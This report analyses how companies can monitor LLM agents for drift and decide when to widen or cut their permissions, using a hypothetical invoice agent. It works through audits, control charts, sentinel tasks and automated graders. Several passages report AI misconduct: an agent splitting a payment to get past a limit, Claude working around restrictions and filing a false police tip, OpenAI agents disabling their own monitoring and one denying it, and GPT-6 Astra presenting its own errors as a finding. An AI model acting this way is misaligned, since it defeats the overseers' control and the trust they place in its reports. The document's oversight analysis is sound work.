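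The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's earlier analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same applied to the newest figure of 27 hours, the true horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

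A tenfold increase in task length also doesn't add the same difficulty at every length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty for the models hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

Task length is probably not the main obstacle for the invoice agent. A clerk needs about three minutes to check a difficult invoice properly, far less than the time horizon of any leading model. But a time horizon is the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time, and even an agent that succeeded 80 percent of the time would get 200 of the week's 1,000 invoices wrong.

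Results from everyday work are less impressive than METR's. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's figures for its own research. Agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks related to inference (running finished models).

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such data with a projected horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success. OpenAI's own estimate for its agents is about 12 minutes and Google's is about 9, so the projection is 133 times the first and 177 times the second. Part of the gap may come from the projection, which Naam derived from a general index of benchmark scores and not from METR's measurements. Some of the tasks employees set may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses.

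The research group Epoch AI tested models on jobs its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. In October, the best two models met 65 percent of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

GPT-6 Astra made one mistake that closely resembled a silent failure. In a trial experiment on other models, it set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A reader who saw only the finished analysis might have believed the finding.

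In November Epoch tested six models, including newer versions of the leading two. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, although the two scored about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

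The "none" result partly reflects how Epoch chose the tasks. Epoch had already removed one, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that job. If Epoch removes every task a model can do, the remaining tasks will always make models look inadequate. Fable's average also rose by 17 points between the two versions, assuming the marking stayed the same.

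Models' judgment also seems to be improving, though it started out weak. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. But METR rated recent models "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

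Better models weaken the prediction that companies will drop most agents because the agents cannot do the job. They also make survival harder to measure, since a company that replaces its agent with a better one every year will have abandoned four or five agents in five years while still automating the same work. The prediction that agents will need human checking still holds. Checking may even become harder, because errors are less obvious in work that is 82 percent right than in work that is mostly wrong.

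### Agents that rewrite software

Expert systems could not repair themselves. In 1980 McDermott's group spent about four person-months rewriting R1, a program of 750 rules. Agents can now do this kind of work on a far larger scale. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, into Rust in 11 days. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code.

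GitHub rebuilt the program that runs its Copilot coding agent. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), in the newsletter Engineer's Codex, the new version has more than 800,000 lines and took about three and a half months. One engineer led most of the work, with a team's support. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the rewrite would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

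Both rewrites weaken the prediction that agents will become too tangled to maintain. Digital kept using XCON as it grew more convoluted, partly because rewriting it was a large project. If a rewrite takes days, a company can do one whenever an agent's instructions and tools become hard to follow.

But both cases had an old program to compare the new one with. When a company changes its payment policy, the old agent's behaviour is the wrong standard, and a person has to decide what the right result is. An agent could have made the yearly changes to XCON's rules much faster, but it would still have needed the facts about new products from the departments that made them.

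*Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of work at OpenAI, where agents can carry out well-defined research tasks while people set the priorities, judge the results and decide whether to deploy a system. Leaving the judging to the agent as well would be risky. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work, so an agent that assessed its own repairs might approve too many of them.

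Faster progress can also create maintenance work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to research. Outsiders cannot fully check this because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

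If developers also retire their models twice as fast, a company like Verint would have to choose and test a replacement every six months instead of every twelve. Agents could run most of those tests, so the cost might not double, but the company would have less time to learn each model's weaknesses.

### From advice to action

Most expert systems gave advice, so a mistake did harm only if someone acted on it. Agents often do the work themselves. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms, update customer records and organise calendars. In simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, the model took about 40 minutes per task and scored 72.6 percent, so it still made many mistakes.

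When the thyroid alert disappeared for new patients, their doctors lost a reminder but could still order the test. But if an agent enters the wrong bank details for a supplier, the record changes at once. The next agent or employee to open it has no particular reason to doubt it, and the error may spread to payments, tax forms and reports.

An agent does not need anyone to take its advice, which weakens the prediction that users will ignore agents as the salespeople ignored Config. It also strengthens the prediction that silent failures will be damaging.

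The Commonwealth Bank's rule-based program for reporting large cash deposits is a close precedent for autonomous agents, since it also ran without a person checking each case. The danger comes from removing the person from the last step, whichever technology replaces them, and LLMs make this possible for many more jobs.

The harm from agents' mistakes could also extend beyond office work. King (2026) is optimistic about systems that plan and run their own laboratory experiments, but warns in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that they could "automate error" and turn faulty reasoning directly into dangerous physical actions.

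### Many companies, few models

Each organisation with an expert system had its own rule base, so a mistake in R1 affected only Digital's orders. Pan and colleagues found that companies mostly build their agents on ready-made models, and Senator names fewer than ten large companies in the race to develop AI. A fault in one popular model could therefore affect thousands of otherwise unrelated businesses.

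Suppose 1,000 companies each have an agent with a 1 percent chance of a serious fault in any week. If the faults are independent, about ten companies have trouble each week, and almost never more than 25. If all the faults come from one shared model, no company has trouble in 99 weeks out of 100, and all 1,000 have trouble in the other week. The average number of faults is the same, but the bad week is much harder to deal with because every company needs extra clerks at the same time, and hundreds of a supplier's customers may be paying it incorrectly.

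Real agents fall between these extremes, because each company writes its own instructions and connects its own tools. A changed supplier number or an outdated note affects only that company.

Sharing a model can also make faults easier to find and fix. When Anthropic's servers gave worse answers in 2025, complaints from many users helped to expose the faults, and the company could correct them for everyone within weeks. Shared dependence therefore weakens the prediction that faults in the model itself will last for years, but strengthens the prediction that some failures will be large and simultaneous. There are few examples of such failures in the record of expert systems. The closest is the error in the Department of Veterans Affairs' shared drug data, which reached hospitals that had not changed their own systems.

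### When an agent gets around a restriction

R1 could try another approach to a problem only if an engineer had written one. An LLM agent can look for alternatives that nobody planned, which is useful when a supplier's code has changed but harmful when the agent has been blocked on purpose.

Suppose the payment tool rejects an invoice for $7,000 because the limit is $5,000. The agent is instructed to send such invoices to the clerk, but also to pay suppliers on time. It makes two payments of $3,500, and the tool accepts both. The supplier gets the right amount, the log records two successful payments, and the person who should have approved the invoice never sees it.

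AI developers have disclosed cases of agents overstepping their limits. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, reported that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. One action, a false tip to a police website, took two months to be detected and reported.

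On 20 October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

Neither disclosure gives a rate that a company could apply to its own agents. The developers run agents on a huge scale and sometimes test them in unusual conditions, so these cases could be very rare in ordinary office work. But both developers also know their models better than any customer does and have more people watching for problems.

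These incidents strengthen the prediction that agents will fail silently, and they extend it to a new type of failure. Many hidden faults in rule-based systems were omissions, such as a missing alert or an unfiled report. An agent can also take an action it was supposed to avoid, and the false denial suggests that asking the agent afterwards may not reveal what happened.

They also make sudden abandonment more plausible. Senator describes a scenario in which competing companies deploy AI before they understand the risks, one application causes a disaster, and governments respond with overly broad rules while funding dries up. Expert systems mostly disappeared one at a time, as users lost interest or maintainers left. After a serious incident with a widely used model, many companies might switch off their agents in the same week, even if those agents were working well.

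## Which monitoring practices catch drift?

No single monitoring practice catches every kind of drift, so a company that runs an LLM agent needs several. The cheapest ones track the agent's surroundings and activity, and can give a warning within a day. Somebody has to check finished work against the original documents to learn how often the agent is wrong, and a small check may take a month to detect a serious decline in accuracy.

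For the hypothetical invoice agent, the practices complement each other roughly as follows:

| What changes | Most likely to catch it | Likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The furniture supplier gets a new code | Watching tables and tools | Sentinel tasks that use other suppliers |
| The AI developer changes its servers without notice | Sentinel tasks | Trial runs |
| The delivery tool starts returning empty results | Activity rates | Watching the supplier table |
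| Payment reminders start to look like invoices | Audit samples | Activity rates |
| The company wants to switch to a new model | Trial runs | Override logs, until after the switch |
| The agent gets one supplier's freight charges wrong, and a clerk corrects them | Override logs | Audits of the final payments |

### Watching tables and tools

The company can list everything the agent relies on, including supplier codes, tool descriptions, policy documents and the model version. Each night a program compares each item with the previous day's copy and sends any differences to the agent's owner. When the furniture supplier's code changes from 1184 to 20417, the owner can search the agent's notes for the old number and correct them before the next invoice arrives.

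A comparison like this would have shown the new amiodarone code at Brigham and Women's Hospital within a day. *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues) reports that Partners Healthcare, which ran the hospital, later began to monitor changes in the codes its alert rules used.

The method depends on a complete list of connections. Oregon Health & Science University had a system that warned analysts when a change in one part of its patient records might affect another, but people had to update the list by hand. *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues, 2017) describes an alert there that stopped working after the hospital discontinued the department it was meant for. The researchers thought retesting the alerts after every change to the wider system was probably not feasible because there were too many changes.

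An agent's log makes the list easier to compile, because it shows which tables and tools the agent has used. But the log leaves out anything needed only for cases that have not come up yet. Comparison also misses changes that don't affect any table or tool. For example, a supplier might start sending payment reminders that look like invoices.

### Activity rates and 226 alert rules

Activity rates measure how often an agent takes actions such as calling a tool, refusing a request or escalating a case to a person. The log already contains the counts, and nobody has to work out how an invoice should have been handled to use them.

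The equivalent for a hospital alert is its firing rate. Kassakian and colleagues examined the firing history of 226 alert rules at OHSU over about five and a half years. One of them looked at a graph for each rule and picked out 21 that seemed abnormal. The team then searched edit records and work logs and talked to analysts, pharmacists and clinical staff. They confirmed that four of the 21 were malfunctions, found innocent explanations for eight, and could not explain the other nine. Neither analysts nor users had noticed any of the malfunctions.

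| Purpose of the alert | What went wrong | Effect on firing |
|---|---|---|
| Make doctors use the standard form for enoxaparin, which prevents blood clots | A new drug list left out the record that the rule looked for | From 60–100 a month to fewer than 10 |
| Give flu vaccinations before patients go home | Nobody switched the alert on for two winters | No seasonal peak in those winters |
| Record the height of cancer patients, which affects drug doses | The hospital discontinued the department in its software | Fell to zero |
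| Recommend antiplatelet drugs for heart disease | Somebody edited the rule | At least doubled, from about 200 a month |

Two of these explanations are incomplete. The enoxaparin alert began to fire less often in May 2015, but the paper dates the new drug list to July, so either one of the dates is wrong or something else contributed. The edit to the heart disease rule added more drugs that should have kept the alert from appearing, but the alert fired more often, and the pharmacy staff who had worked on the change could not explain why.

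Recent faults were easier to explain than old ones. *Clinical Decision Support Malfunctions* (Kassakian, 2016), an earlier thesis on the same data, reports that pharmacy staff immediately recognised the enoxaparin fault as their own mistake when they heard about it the following February. Some of the other changes were up to five years old, and the hospital's software had overwritten earlier versions of the rules. A company that saves every version of an agent's instructions would have a better chance of tracing a fault.

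The study also compared the expert's eye with control charts. A control chart plots a number over time, with limits that normal variation should rarely cross. The researchers used four tests:

- one point more than three standard deviations from the average
- two out of three consecutive points more than two standard deviations away, on the same side
- eight or more consecutive points on the same side of the average
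- six or more points steadily rising or falling.

The last three tests check for patterns too small or gradual to cross the main limit. They can also catch large changes that the first test misses, as the second and third tests did with the enoxaparin fault.

Only 154 of the 226 rules were steady enough for the charts. The flu alert, for example, was too seasonal. Among the 154, the charts flagged 18 of the 19 rules that the expert had considered abnormal, but also 44 of the 135 that the expert had considered normal. The expert had therefore considered only 29 percent of the flagged rules abnormal. Nobody investigated the other 44, so some may have had real faults that the expert overlooked.

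Changing the statistical method might not have made much difference. According to *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records*, an earlier comparison of six methods found that all six could identify known malfunctions in four clinical decision support systems. But known malfunctions may be easier to detect than undiscovered ones.

Suppose the invoice agent normally sends 200 of its 1,000 weekly invoices to the clerk. If only chance changes that number, it should stay between 162 and 238 in nearly every week. If the delivery tool starts returning empty results and the agent escalates another 100 invoices, the chart will show the jump immediately. But if one supplier's new code affects only eight invoices a week, the total will stay well within the limits.

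Separate charts for each supplier would make the eight invoices easier to see but produce more false alarms. If each chart has a 0.3 percent chance of a false alarm in a given week, 200 charts will produce one about every two weeks.

Somebody also has to find out why a rate has changed. When an alert about infection precautions rose sharply at the Mayo Clinic, the clinic's panel of more than 30 experts was unfamiliar with the alert. Al Wahsh and colleagues needed two focus groups, one technical and one clinical, to connect the rise with the end of universal masking. Activity rates also cannot reveal mistakes that leave an agent's pattern of activity unchanged. An agent that pays a reminder as if it were a new invoice makes the same tool calls as it would for an actual new invoice.

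### Sentinel tasks

A sentinel task is a fixed test case with a known answer that the company runs repeatedly on the live system. The invoice company could put the same 30 invoices through the agent every morning, with payments going to a bank account the company owns. Since the invoices stay the same, a different result suggests that the model, instructions, tools or data have changed.

Pan and colleagues found that several teams had built similar sets of test cases. The teams started with expert-approved questions and answers, then added examples from live use that an expert had reviewed.

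Because an LLM's output varies, running each test once a day may not be enough. If a fault makes the agent fail a test 30 percent of the time, the company has a 30 percent chance of noticing the fault on the first day and an 83 percent chance by the fifth. A healthy agent will also fail occasionally, so an engineer should rerun a failed test several times before looking for a fault.

Sentinel tasks can also go out of date, like the old test patients who would still have triggered the thyroid alert. The invoice company should therefore recreate some of its test suppliers and orders each week, using the same process as for real ones. It also has to update the expected answers when it changes a policy.

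A model might behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, notes that some models have detected when people were evaluating them. A test invoice from "Test Supplier 1" for exactly $1,000 would be easy to recognise, so the company should base its tests on real invoices. But even realistic tests cannot detect a change in the mix of cases, such as a growing share of foreign invoices.

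### Trial runs before a model change

Before switching to a new model, the company can run it alongside the old one for a week. Both receive every invoice, but only the old model can make payments. The new model's requests go to copies of the tools, which record the requests without carrying them out.

The clerk then needs to read only the invoices on which the two models disagree. Suppose there are 40:

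| Result on the 40 invoices | Number |
|---|---|
| Old model right, new model wrong | 25 |
| New model right, old model wrong | 10 |
| Both wrong, in different ways | 5 |

The new model made 15 more mistakes than the old one on the 1,000 invoices, a difference of 1.5 percentage points. At three minutes per invoice, the clerk found this in two hours, while checking all 1,000 would have taken 50 hours. The 25 new mistakes also show which kind of invoice the new model gets wrong.

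The clerk never sees an invoice that both models got wrong in the same way. Two versions from the same developer may well share some weaknesses, so their agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right. The trial week can also miss rare cases, since a type of invoice that makes up one in 1,000 has a 37 percent chance of not appearing that week.

A trial run covers only changes the company knows about in advance. Several of the faults that affected Claude and Claude Code in 2025 and 2026 reached users even though the model had not changed.

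### Override logs

An override log records when people reject or correct what a system proposes, and ideally why. The comments people leave can be more useful than the number of overrides. Kassakian cites studies in which doctors overrode 40 to 96 percent of alerts, so a high override rate does not necessarily mean an alert is broken.

Aaron and colleagues studied the comments that doctors and other staff typed when dismissing alerts at Partners Healthcare. Over nearly two years, 282 rules produced alerts, and 120 of them drew at least ten comments. The researchers read up to 50 comments for each of these 120 rules and compared them with the rule and the patients' records. They found that 62 rules were broken and another 13 could be improved. Together these made up 27 percent of the 282 rules, and the true share may have been higher because the researchers did not review rules with fewer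 than ten comments.

One broken alert was about digoxin, a heart drug that is riskier for patients with low potassium. The alert was supposed to appear if a patient's potassium was low or nobody had measured it recently. But it also appeared when the laboratory had entered a word instead of a number, such as "hemolyzed", which means the blood sample was damaged. One user commented, "Inappropriate warning as K [potassium] is 4.3". After the hospital group corrected the rule, weekly alerts fell from 977 to 474.

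The firing rate might not have exposed this fault, because a rule that has been wrong from the start can fire at a steady rate, leaving no change for a control chart to detect. User comments can reveal such a rule because users know something about the patient that the rule does not take into account.

The researchers also tested three ways to decide which rules to investigate first:

| Ranking method | Malfunctions among the top 20 rules |
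|---|---|
| How often users left a comment | 8 |
| Share of comments with annoyed words or punctuation | 16 |
| A simple language classifier trained on labelled comments | 17 |

A random selection would have contained about 12, so selecting by the number of comments was worse than choosing at random. The list of words expressing annoyance did almost as well as the classifier and took much less work. In the end, the organisation decided that its staff could read every comment each day, since comments averaged only 25 characters.

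People cannot override an alert that never appears, and Wright and colleagues considered missing alerts especially hard to detect. Digital's problem reports for XCON had a similar weakness.

The invoice company's log would have an even larger gap, because the agent pays most invoices without anyone approving them. Supplier complaints could fill part of it, but suppliers are more likely to complain about underpayment than overpayment.

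Asking users for ratings might not help much. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* reports that users of a hospital's LLM system rated only 47 of 815 answers, 25 positively and 22 negatively. A participant in a NIST workshop predicted that people would ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. The company could instead record every correction automatically and ask the clerk for a brief reason.

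### How many invoices should the clerk audit?

An audit sample is a random selection of finished cases that people check in full. The clerk should work from the original invoice, order and delivery record, and decide on the right payment before looking at what the agent did. The sample has to include invoices the agent paid without approval, because nobody else has checked them.

Suppose earlier checks have shown that the agent normally makes mistakes on 2 percent of invoices. The number of mistakes in a sample will vary by chance, so the company needs an alarm limit high enough to avoid frequent false alarms. A common choice is three standard deviations above the normal rate:

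limit = p + 3√(p(1−p)/n)

Here p is the normal error rate and n is the number of invoices in the weekly sample. The square root is the standard deviation of the sample's error rate, assuming mistakes are independent. For a sample of 100, it is √(0.02 × 0.98/100), or 0.014. The limit is therefore 0.02 + 0.042 = 0.062, or 6.2 errors, so the alarm sounds when the clerk finds seven.

If the true error rate rises to 5 percent, the clerk will find an average of five errors a week. The chance of finding seven or more in a given week is only about 23 percent, so the alarm takes 4.3 weeks on average to sound. There is a 4 percent chance that it will not have sounded after 12 weeks.

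A sample of 400 halves the standard deviation to 0.007. The limit falls to 0.041, or 16.4 errors, so the alarm sounds at 17. With a true error rate of 5 percent, the clerk now finds an average of 20 errors a week and at least 17 in 79 percent of weeks, so detection takes 1.3 weeks on average.

If the error rate stays at 2 percent, the smaller sample produces a false alarm about every five years and the larger sample about every six. False alarms would be more common if mistakes came in clusters, for example if the agent misread 20 similar invoices from one supplier.

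The company should look into individual errors without waiting for an alarm. A fault that affects eight invoices a week has a 57 percent chance of appearing in a sample of 100, but when it does appear, it usually adds only one error to the count. If the clerk traces that error to an old supplier code, the company can fix the fault without any statistics.

Audits become less informative as agents improve. Suppose an agent's error rate rises to two and a half times its normal level, from 0.2 percent to 0.5 percent. If auditors check 100 invoices a week, an alarm that sounds at two errors takes about 11 weeks on average to detect the rise. It also sounds falsely about once a year.

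### Why a slow decline escapes a fixed limit

A fixed limit treats each week separately, so it can miss an agent's slow decline if no single week is very bad. Suppose the error rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a week, from 2 to 3 percent over ten weeks. Errors are then 50 percent more common, but with 100 audits a week there is only about a 15 percent chance that the alarm has sounded.

The problem gets worse if the company then recalculates the normal rate from its latest audits. With a new baseline of 3 percent, the alarm limit rises from seven errors to nine. If the error rate later reaches 5 percent, the alarm will sound in only about 6 percent of weeks, so detection will take 16 weeks on average instead of four. The company should therefore keep the baseline from a period when someone confirmed the agent was working properly, and change it only after investigating.

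The OHSU researchers had a related difficulty. They were using old data, so they had to calculate one average for the whole period, including any months when a rule was broken. They expected charts to work on more rules if a hospital confirmed each rule's normal firing rate in advance.

A cumulative-sum chart detects small, lasting changes sooner because it carries evidence over from one week to the next. The company picks a reference number between the two errors it expects in a normal week and the five it wants to detect, say three. Each week it adds the number of errors to a running total and subtracts three. If the total falls below zero, the company resets it to zero. In symbols:

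new total = max(0, old total + errors − 3)

The cumulative-sum chart sounds an alarm when its total reaches six. If the clerk finds four, five, three and six errors in successive weeks, the total goes from 1 to 3, stays at 3 and then reaches 6. The alarm sounds in the fourth week, although no single week had the seven errors needed to trigger the ordinary alarm.

The table shows the average number of weeks until an alarm if the error rate stays at a given level:

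| True error rate | 100 audits, fixed limit | 100 audits, cumulative sum | 400 audits, fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (a false alarm) | 246 | About 460 | 297 |
| 3% | 32 | 20 | 10 |
| 5% | 4.3 | 3.6 | 1.3 |

The cumulative sum helps most with the smaller rise, and it produces about half as many false alarms for the same amount of auditing. But it still detects a rise more slowly than a sample four times as large. Very small changes also remain hard to detect. If the error rate settles at 2.5 percent, the total will fall in an average week and may take a long time to reach six.

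### How far can a company trust automated graders?

An LLM can grade all 1,000 invoices for much less than a clerk would cost, but how well it detects the agent's errors depends largely on the kind of error. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 percent of clearly dangerous commands, but when Kaynar and colleagues used an LLM to block fabricated answers, it blocked almost as many correct answers as wrong ones. A grader can recognise many dangerous commands from the text alone, whereas a wrong delivery figure may look the same as a correct one. The invoice company's grader therefore needs its own access to the original records, preferably not through the tool that misled the agent.

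Even an imperfect grader can help detect a change in the agent's error rate. Suppose it catches 80 percent of the agent's mistakes and wrongly flags 3 percent of correct payments. If the agent's true error rate is 2 percent, the grader flags about 45 of the 1,000 invoices: 16 real errors and 29 correct payments. If the true rate is 5 percent, it flags about 68.

The same formula puts the alarm threshold at 66 flags. A rise to 5 percent would set off the alarm in about 64 percent of weeks, so the grader would detect it in about a week and a half. It would do so much faster than a clerk who audits 100 invoices, even though most of the grader's flags are wrong in a normal week.

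But the calculation works only if the grader stays the same. If an update makes the grader wrongly flag 5 percent of correct payments instead of 3 percent, it will flag about 65 invoices a week, and the alarm will sound in nearly half of all weeks even though the agent has not changed. An update that makes the grader miss more errors is worse, because it can hide a real decline.

The clerk's audits can measure how reliable the grader is, but only slowly. A sample of 100 invoices contains about two errors in a normal week, so after ten weeks the company will have about 20 errors to compare with the grader's verdicts. If the grader caught 16 of these, its true catch rate could plausibly be from 58 to 92 percent.

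Giving the grader its own sentinel tasks is faster. The company can keep 200 finished cases, put known errors into half of them, and have the grader score them every week. If the number of errors it catches falls from 80 to 60, the grader has probably changed and the company should not trust its latest scores. Before a planned update, the old and new graders can score the same cases. The clerk's attention may also decline, and including a few cases with known errors in each audit sample would show this.

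Companies seem to be cautious about relying on graders alone. Among the deployed agents in the survey by Pan and colleagues, 52 percent used an LLM to judge the output and 42 percent used fixed rules, based on 31 answers. All the interviewed teams that used an LLM judge also had people review some of the work. The judge gave each response a confidence score. Experts reviewed the responses with the lowest scores, and people also checked a random sample of those with high scores. Without that sample, a silent failure could continue for as long as the judge kept giving high scores.

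### Do audits use up the time that agents save?

If a proper check takes three minutes, auditing 100 invoices a week takes the clerk five hours, auditing 400 takes 20 hours, and auditing all 1,000 would take 50 hours. Auditing 400 therefore uses 40 percent of the time the company would save by leaving every invoice to the agent.

Whether the larger sample is worthwhile depends on how often the agent gets worse. A rise in its error rate from 2 to 5 percent causes 30 extra mistakes a week. If each costs $390, the mistakes before the alarm cost about $50,000 with the smaller sample and $15,000 with the larger one. The larger sample saves $35,000 each time, but it takes an extra 780 hours a year, which cost about $31,000 at $40 an hour. The company would roughly break even if the error rate rose this much once a year.

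The company could also vary the sample size. If it audits 400 invoices a week for three weeks after each of four known changes in a year, and 100 a week for the rest of the year, the audits take 440 hours a year instead of 1,040. The company would detect problems quickly when they are most likely, though an unannounced change could still go unnoticed for a month.

Official guidance does not yet settle how much monitoring is enough. Rao and colleagues held three workshops in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers for their NIST publication. They divide monitoring into six kinds, covering whether a system still works as intended, its infrastructure, its interaction with people, security, legal compliance and large-scale effects. Drift in the invoice agent's work mostly falls under the first.

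The publication describes problems but does not prescribe solutions. Participants found it hard to establish a baseline and to decide how large a deviation should trigger a review. They often lacked cases with known correct answers, and they worried about the cost of human reviewers. It remained unclear how often to monitor and whether to do it on a schedule or after particular events.

NIST has also begun work on standards for agents. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) describes a programme focused on security and on how agents work with other systems and prove their identity. Better identification could make an agent's actions easier to trace, but a company would still have to choose its own sample sizes and alarm limits.

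## When should an agent's permissions be widened or cut?

A company should widen an agent's permissions for one type of action at a time, once people have checked enough of that work. It should cut them as soon as those checks no longer apply to the system in use. The cut should be automatic, because the people who would otherwise make it may not know anything has changed.

### Four levels of permission

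The hypothetical invoice company could use four levels:

| Level | What happens to an invoice | Evidence needed to reach this level |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest | The agent recommends a payment and the clerk makes it | The agent passes the fixed test cases |
| Act after approval | The agent prepares the payment and the clerk releases it with a click | 300 checked suggestions without a serious failure |
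| Act within limits | The agent pays up to $5,000 per order and the clerk audits a sample | 3,000 checked payments without a serious failure, few ordinary mistakes, and working alarms |
| Act freely | The agent pays any amount | Probably no amount of evidence would be enough for payments |

A serious failure here means something like paying the wrong bank account. Paying for two missing chairs is an ordinary mistake.

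One agent can have different permission levels for different actions. The invoice agent can search purchase orders freely, because a search changes nothing, but it should need approval to change a supplier's bank details. Anthropic sorts Claude Code's actions similarly when users turn on its automated check. Claude can read and search files without the check. It can also edit files inside the user's project without it, because programmers can review and undo those edits. Most other actions, such as running commands and fetching web pages, go through the check.

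Before the agent pays invoices without a clerk's check, its ordinary mistakes should also cost less than the checks that would prevent them. A three-minute check costs $2 at $40 an hour. If each mistake costs $390 and the clerk catches every one, checking saves money when the agent gets more than about 0.5 percent of invoices wrong.

The agent in this example gets 2 percent of invoices wrong, so each unchecked invoice loses the company an average of $7.80. The agent should therefore still ask for approval, unless the company later recovers about three-quarters of the money lost to errors. It could pay some invoices without approval, such as repeat orders from long-standing suppliers, if audits show that fewer than 0.5 percent of those go wrong.

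### How much does a clean record prove?

Suppose the clerk checks n payments and finds no serious failure. If the true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 clean invoices, the company can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent.

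With 1,000 invoices a week, a rate of 0.1 percent would still mean one serious failure a week. If each cost the full $5,000, the company would lose $260,000 a year. A single failure among the checked cases raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the company would need about 4,700 cases to support the same claim.

Only properly checked cases count towards n. At 100 audits a week, the company needs 30 weeks to collect 3,000 cases, although the agent will have handled 30,000 invoices by then. The same 3,000 cases can also support a much weaker claim than 0.1 percent:

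| Complication | Cases that effectively count | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| The model changed after the first 2,000 cases | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| The clerk notices only 13.6% of failures | About 410 | 0.7% |
| A failure affects all of a supplier's invoices, and there are 200 suppliers | About 200 | 1.5% |
| The company wants a bound for foreign invoices, which are 5% of the total | 150 | 2% |

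Testers in Anthropic's experiment on approvals refused 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. Checking payments is a different job, but a clerk who approves without reading might do no better.

A clean record also applies only to the kinds of cases it contains. Three thousand payments under $5,000 are weak evidence about a $50,000 invoice, which may involve a contract or payment in stages. The company could first raise the limit to $10,000 and have the clerk approve invoices between $5,000 and $10,000 until enough of them have gone through.

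Software can make the same mistake about past approvals. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its automated check had missed, it found that the check had usually detected the danger but misclassified the action as approved by the user. In some cases the user had approved a similar action earlier, but Anthropic notes that a single approval doesn't establish a pattern.

### Which events should cut permissions?

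Some events make the old evidence less relevant, and others mean that nobody is collecting new evidence:

| Event | Cut | What restores the permission |
|---|---|---|
| An alarm sounds | The affected invoices go back to approval | Somebody finds and fixes the cause, or extra audits show a normal error rate |
| A tool changes | Actions that use the tool go back to approval | The test cases pass and the clerk checks a batch of live invoices |
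| The company switches to a new model | All payments go back to approval | A trial run and new audits |
| Nobody completes the weekly audit for two weeks | The payment limit falls to zero | The clerk completes the missing audits |
| The agent's owner leaves | All payments go back to approval | A named successor takes over and receives a test alarm |

The agent works just as well the day after its owner leaves, but its alarms may go to an inbox nobody reads.

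The company can build the audit rule into the payment tool's code. The tool stores an expiry date, and each completed audit moves the date forward by two weeks. If the audits stop, the tool starts rejecting payments and the invoices go to the clerk.

The agent must not be able to change the date. Anthropic's check has a default rule against Claude editing its own permission settings. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude stops and a person has to take over.

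It can make sense to cut permissions first and investigate afterwards, even though many alarms will be false. Suppose an agent handles 500 repeat orders a week and normally gets 0.3 percent of them wrong. Checking every order would cost $1,000 a week and normally prevent only $585 in mistakes, so the company lets the agent pay without checks. If the error rate rose to 2 percent, checking would prevent $3,900 in mistakes. After an alarm, temporary checks are therefore worth their cost if there is at least a one-in-eight chance that the error rate has really risen to 2 percent.

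### Why should evidence expire when nothing seems to have changed?

A company cannot cut an agent's permissions in response to a change it has not noticed. Commonwealth Bank had successfully tested its reporting of large cash deposits, but the result no longer applied to some deposits after the bank added a transaction code in November 2012. If the bank had been required to repeat the test every three months, and had included a new deposit with the new code, it could have found the gap by February 2013 instead of August 2015.

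The length of time that evidence stays valid determines how many audits the company needs:

audits per week = 3 / (highest acceptable failure rate × weeks the evidence lasts)

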